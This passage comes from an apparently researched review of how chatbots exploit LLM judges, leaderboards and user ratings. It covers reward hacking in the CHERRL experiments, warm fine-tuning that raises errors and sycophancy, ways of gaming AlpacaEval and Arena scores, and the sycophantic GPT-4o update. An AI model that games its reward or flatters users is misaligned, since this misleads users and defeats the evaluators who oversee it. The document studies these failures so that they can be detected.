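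If a judge penalises padding but can recognise a long reply more easily than a missing fact, the chatbot may learn to avoid the penalty by leaving things out. Alyosify and colleagues' shortened replies similarly lacked necessary information more often. The developer would have to score completeness and conciseness separately during training and check whether improving one worsens the other.

### Training with a known bias

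In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has, so it is hard to say when a chatbot has started to exploit one. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), uses two judges. One scores the reply against a rubric, from 0 to 1. The other checks for a single feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it:

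reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, the researchers can see when the reward rises while the rubric score stays flat or falls. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with four bonuses on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks with explicit instructions. The tone bonus rewarded polite or reassuring endings, such as blessing phrases. The others rewarded particular words, praise of the reply itself, and a fixed three-part format.

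The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring replies. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent answer:

| Bonus for | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Format | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

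Some of these starting points are more certain than others. The format run on VerInstruct changed so gradually that the estimated start ranges from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. The estimates for tone on HealthBench all fall within 11 steps of each other.

The same bonus for tone led to the earliest hacking on the health dataset and none on VerInstruct. Health advice often ends with a kind word or an invitation to ask more questions. Wang and colleagues think the model rarely ended its VerInstruct replies with polite phrases, so it had few chances to learn that they raised its score. They think longer training might have produced hacking in both of the runs that showed none.

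They also propose a more general rule, that a model finds a bias sooner if the feature it rewards tends to occur in good replies early in training. This fits the six runs where hacking appeared, but their follow-up tests count against it. They repeated two of the runs with smaller and larger bonuses and measured each feature's link with good replies over the first 30 and the first 60 steps. In five of the six comparisons, the format feature on VerInstruct had the stronger link, yet the model found the rewarded words on HealthBench at least 180 steps sooner. How often the model already uses a feature, which Lyu and colleagues include in their prediction, may be a better predictor.

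Hacking also began sooner when the bonus was larger. When particular words earned the bonus on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Even a bonus of 0.3 is large next to a rubric score that can't exceed 1. The experiments are good evidence of how hacking develops once a judge has a strong bias, but they can't show how often the weaker biases of real judges lead to it.

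### Damage that one benchmark missed

Wang and colleagues tested the models trained on HealthBench to see what the hacking had cost:

| Model | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Trained with no bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for tone | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Training with no bonus raised the model's HealthBench score by 4.6 points. Adding a bonus for polite endings eliminated nearly all of that gain, and a bonus for self-praise left the score well below where it had started. With the bonus for polite endings, replies could earn a high reward without better medical content, which is probably why training improved that content less. The polite endings themselves were probably harmless.

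The first two kinds of hacking barely showed up in scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which an LLM judge compares chatbots' replies. The model trained with the bonus for tone even scored slightly higher than the one trained with no bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned habits that Arena-Hard's judge happened to favor. If so, testing a chatbot with a judge that shares the training judge's preferences can hide the damage.

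They offer this only as a hypothesis, and simpler explanations are possible. A model that scores around 10 out of 100 can't fall much further, and a loss of medical quality may not affect answers to general questions. The self-praise run did fall on Arena-Hard, to 8.5, but a model trained on VerInstruct with no bonus also scored 8.5, so a drop of that size can occur without hacking. The damage was much clearer on IFBench, which tests instruction following. The models trained on VerInstruct scored 33.3 there with no bonus and between 23.7 and 27.3 after hacking.

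Reading the chatbot's replies during training may catch the problem earlier than a benchmark would. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that searches the training records for habits that appear over time, such as a polite closing phrase that becomes suspicious only when every reply has one. The agent does not see which feature earned the bonus. The better of its two versions dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents a run. Simpler monitors, which checked a few replies from one step at a time, missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs.

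The agent worked from the records of finished runs, so it would mainly be useful for choosing an earlier version of the chatbot to go back to. Because the main comparison covered only the six runs in which hacking had occurred, it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm over a chatbot that had simply learned to write better.

### Training a chatbot to sound warm

A developer can also change a chatbot's tone through supervised fine-tuning, in which the chatbot learns to imitate example replies rather than to earn high scores from a judge. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used this method to test whether a warmer tone has side effects. Their results are relevant here because training a chatbot on politeness scores might produce similar replies, but they aren't a case of reward hacking,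 since there was no reward to exploit.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

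All five warm models made more mistakes than the originals. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The overall increase on plain questions was 7.4 points by the study's statistical model, below the 10 to 30 points given in the study's abstract. The gap grew to 11 points when the user included a wrong answer with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user wrote that they were sad.

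Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate whatever the style of the examples. To check for this, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the first version of the study, used this control on only two models. The later addition of GPT-4o makes the control more convincing.

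The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 7 points. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and maths, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Instructing the models to be warm, without extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

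The control can't show which part of the warm style caused the errors. The rewrites may have changed more than the tone, and the researchers compared only 50 of them with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes turned a clear correction into a gentle suggestion, the models may have learned to correct people less often. The cold rewrites could have had the opposite effect by making corrections blunter.

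Warmth in this study also goes beyond politeness, which doesn't require agreeing with the user. But criteria such as "respectful and considerate" don't make that distinction, and scoring only politeness gives a judge no basis for marking down a kind reply that confirms a mistake. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because its replies were too sycophantic.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples in which someone disagrees kindly, as a good therapist might, but they haven't tested either idea. A developer could adapt their experiments into a check to run during any training for tone, by asking the chatbot factual questions with known answers, adding a sad remark and a wrong guess to some of them, and seeing whether it still corrects the guess.

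## Leaderboards and released chatbots

Public leaderboards and product launches give developers a reason to raise a score. Evidence from them is harder to interpret than evidence from a training experiment, because nobody controls what changes between one chatbot and the next, but it covers products that millions of people used.

### AlpacaEval and the verbosity prompt

AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that began in 2023, used an LLM judge to rank chatbots on their answers to the same 805 instructions. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline model. The judge compared each chatbot's answer with the baseline's and gave the probability that the chatbot's was better. The chatbot's win rate was the average of these probabilities, so one that matched the baseline would get 50%.

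Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could move this number. They added one sentence to the chatbot's prompt, telling it either to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates before and after their correction for length:

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
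|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

With the standard prompt, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were practically tied. A developer could have put Claude almost nine points ahead by telling it to be detailed, without changing the model.

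### Setting the length term to zero

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the chatbot's answers had been as long as the baseline's. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(chatbot wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(M + φ × tanh(d) + I)))

M is the difference in strength between the chatbot and the baseline. I adjusts for how hard each instruction is. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and φ is how strongly length affects this chatbot's results. The regression estimates φ from whether the chatbot does better on questions where its answer is relatively long. The tanh function flattens large differences. It is 0.76 when d is 1 and 0.96 when d is 2, so the second standard deviation adds much less than the first.

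To get the corrected win rate, the researchers keep the fitted values, set the length term to zero and calculate the probabilities again. Suppose φ is 1 for two invented chatbots, I is 0, and each answer differs from the baseline's by one standard deviation:

| | M | Length term | Win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy chatbot | −0.4 | +0.76 | 59% | 40% |
| Terse chatbot | +0.4 | −0.76 | 41% | 60% |

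The wordy chatbot is the weaker of the two but leads until the correction reverses their order.

The real leaderboard changed in a similar way. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were only a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A small Mistral model whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's fell eight places. It wrote 16 answers to each question and submitted the one a reward model rated best. Most of the models that fell furthest were open models tuned on human or automated preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers, though they have no direct evidence that anyone did so deliberately.

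The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

Developers can also game a length-corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut them to a few characters, except where the original was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. Because the regression treated shortness as the cause of the terrible results, it predicted that the chatbot would do well at full length. The altered answers had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7% but a corrected rate of 25.9%. Penalising large values of the length coefficient φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reached a corrected win rate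 of 86.5% with a program that answered every question with the same uninformative text, which they had written to confuse the judge.

### Whether the correction removes content too

Longer answers often contain more, and the regression doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added content. If a chatbot does better on the questions where it writes more because those answers include a necessary warning or a worked example, φ will absorb some of that benefit and the correction will remove it. The table above may contain a case of this. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise, its win rate against its ordinary answers was 41.9% even after the correction. The short answers may have left out something useful, or the correction may have been too weak, and the win rates are consistent with both explanations.

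The best reply to this objection is that the correction moved the ranking closer to the one from human votes. If the correction had mostly removed content that people valued, the ranking should have moved further away. This supports using the corrected score to rank a varied set of chatbots. It is much weaker evidence for using the score to compare two versions of one chatbot, since one version might be longer because its developer fixed an omission.

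Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the developer wants to compare replies at equal length. Customers receive replies at their actual length, so the uncorrected score also matters for a product. A large gap between the corrected and uncorrected scores is a good reason to read some of the replies.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes need a similar correction. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, added style to this calculation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes:

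P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The four z values compare the replies on length in tokens and on the number of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ is the influence of the corresponding feature on the vote. The z values use the relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B), because 20 extra tokens hardly matter in a reply of 500 but double a reply of 20. The value is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, before the researchers rescale it to make the features comparable.

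Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. At that coefficient, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111. Replies with lists tend to be long, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the influence of length.

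The adjustment moved several models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the markdown control than from the length control, although length affects votes more. A model's rank depends on both what voters like and how much its style differs from its rivals', and Opus seems to have lost more from its plain formatting than from its brevity.

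Arena votes come from people, so a preference for long replies isn't peculiar to LLM judges. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the six LLM judges they studied valued length less than Arena's voters did. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had people compare an answer with a padded version, only about a third preferred the padded one. Much of the Arena voters' apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for what longer replies contain. LMSYS noted that a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem makes a reply longer and can also make it better, and that its regression counts part of that improvement as style. The group planned randomised trials to separate style from quality.

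### Votes for a cheerful tone

Arena, as the site is now called, later added emojis and tone to the analysis. The LLM Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each chatbot's tone in a conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. "Neutral" meant calm and factual, "positive" friendly and supportive, and "very positive" extremely enthusiastic.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative replies, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and vote for the one that does it well. The advantage of a positive tone remained when the analysis left out formatting.

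These figures are the closest a leaderboard comes to measuring politeness, but they don't isolate it. A refusal or a half-finished answer may sound neutral or mildly negative, but voters would reject it in any tone because it doesn't help. A calm, courteous reply also counts as neutral on this scale, so the analysis measures enthusiasm more than politeness.

### What Arena corrects for in 2026

Style control has become routine. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena decided in August 2025 to rank its search leaderboard without style control by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control was already the default for chat. A bug report titled *Text style control is out of sync* shows that Arena was still publishing a style-controlled text ranking after Gemini 3.5 Flash joined in May 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown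 Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard, based on human votes, that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time.

In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections. It had begun to turn some conversations with a single chatbot into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena gave each bias its own term in the regression, as it had done for length.

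None of these adjustments checks whether a reply is true. Since July 2026, visitors have been able to select a ranking that combines votes with a check of factual claims, which has a default weight of 25%. The company has labelled more than two million claims from real conversations for this check. Arena expects reaching the top to be nearly impossible for an inaccurate model or for an accurate but unhelpful one. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the option was off by default at launch, and visitors had to find it under "Corrections".

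The leaderboard has also begun to use automated judging with AutoEval, which launched on 30 July 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. A reward model trained on millions of past votes compares a new chatbot's replies with existing ones and gives the chatbot a provisional score in under an hour. Arena reports that its reward model for text predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, the rank correlation between AutoEval scores and scores from live votes was above 0.98.

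Those results are good evidence that AutoEval can predict the leaderboard, but weaker evidence that it recognises better replies, because a model trained on votes will also learn voters' liking for length and cheerfulness. AutoEval uses the same ranking method as the live leaderboard, so a correction for style can remove some of this effect afterwards. Chatbots with similar scores remain difficult to rank. AutoEval picked the stronger of two chatbots more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart. A 10-point gap on Arena's scale means that the stronger chatbot wins about 51.4% of votes. When two chatbots are within five points of each other, even the human votes can't reliably separate them.

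### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced two models that anyone could download. It advertised one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score of 1417 on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. That score was near the top of the leaderboard, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that was different from the one people could download.

Within days, LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies, add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and release more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's replies in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.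 According to AiNews, the downloadable model then ranked below several older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta had partly disclosed the customisation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". Meta told journalists that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. The larger fault was to print the score beside a different product. A developer who downloaded Maverick because of the 1417 score would have received a model that voters liked much less.

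Arena's analysis of tone suggests that charm helped the experimental Maverick win over voters. When Arena adjusted the ranking for formatting, tone and emojis, the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 dropped, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. This doesn't prove that charm was the only difference between the two Mavericks, because Meta hasn't published how it trained the experimental one.

Developers can also tune for voters without special training, by testing several variants and choosing among them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated how companies tested models privately on Arena and then published only some of the scores. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4. If a company tests ten equally good variants and random error moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Publishing only that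 score exaggerates the company's progress. If the variants differ in style, the company will also tend to release the one whose style voters like best. Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two weeks after the dispute over Maverick, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company has published two accounts. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), discusses the training and describes behaviour worse than flattery, such as encouraging impulsive actions and fuelling users' anger.

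OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect. A user plans to quit a steady job to sell candles. The main signal scores a frank reply one point higher than an enthusiastic one, while the thumbs data scores the enthusiastic reply two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If its share falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the enthusiastic reply leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

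Before the launch, the company had run several kinds of checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including those on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small group of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None in the release process |

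The expert testers hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, but the thumbs ratings were also the source of the new reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, they will do so in both the test and the training data. The panel of judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, since the judges rated the trained chatbot favorably as long as they used the training rubric.

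The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try models early.

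OpenAI's accounts don't establish that the thumbs data caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so generally. Finding the cause would require training several versions of the model, each leaving out one change. The episode is stronger evidence about testing than about the cause, because OpenAI had both the favourable results and the testers' doubts before the launch.

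OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included the kind of sycophancy measurement that had been missing. On prompts resembling real conversations that might provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so some improvement on such a test was expected. Its early figures from actual use are more persuasive, with sycophantic replies 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

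### Whether people benefit from the replies they like

People might reasonably prefer long or warm replies if those replies helped them more. Controlled studies of users give some reasons for doubt.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues published a study in 2025 in which people read a question with an LLM's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. They generally overestimated it. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty, people's estimates improved. A user who rates a long reply as very helpful may therefore be reporting how convincing it was.

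Length can also outweigh accuracy in ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji gave people and LLM judges answers with deliberate flaws. Both groups rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A wrong date is harder to notice than a short answer, because the reader has to know the subject or look it up.

The best evidence on flattery comes from two experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues ran in 2025 with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those with the agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

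The participants were judging their own conflicts, and some may have been in the right. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with the other person. But unlike the GPT-4o episode, it kept the situation the same while changing how agreeable the chatbot was. A developer who relied on ratings or return visits would have chosen the agreeable version. To detect the harm, the developer would have needed to ask users about something other than the chatbot, such as whether they still planned to apologise.
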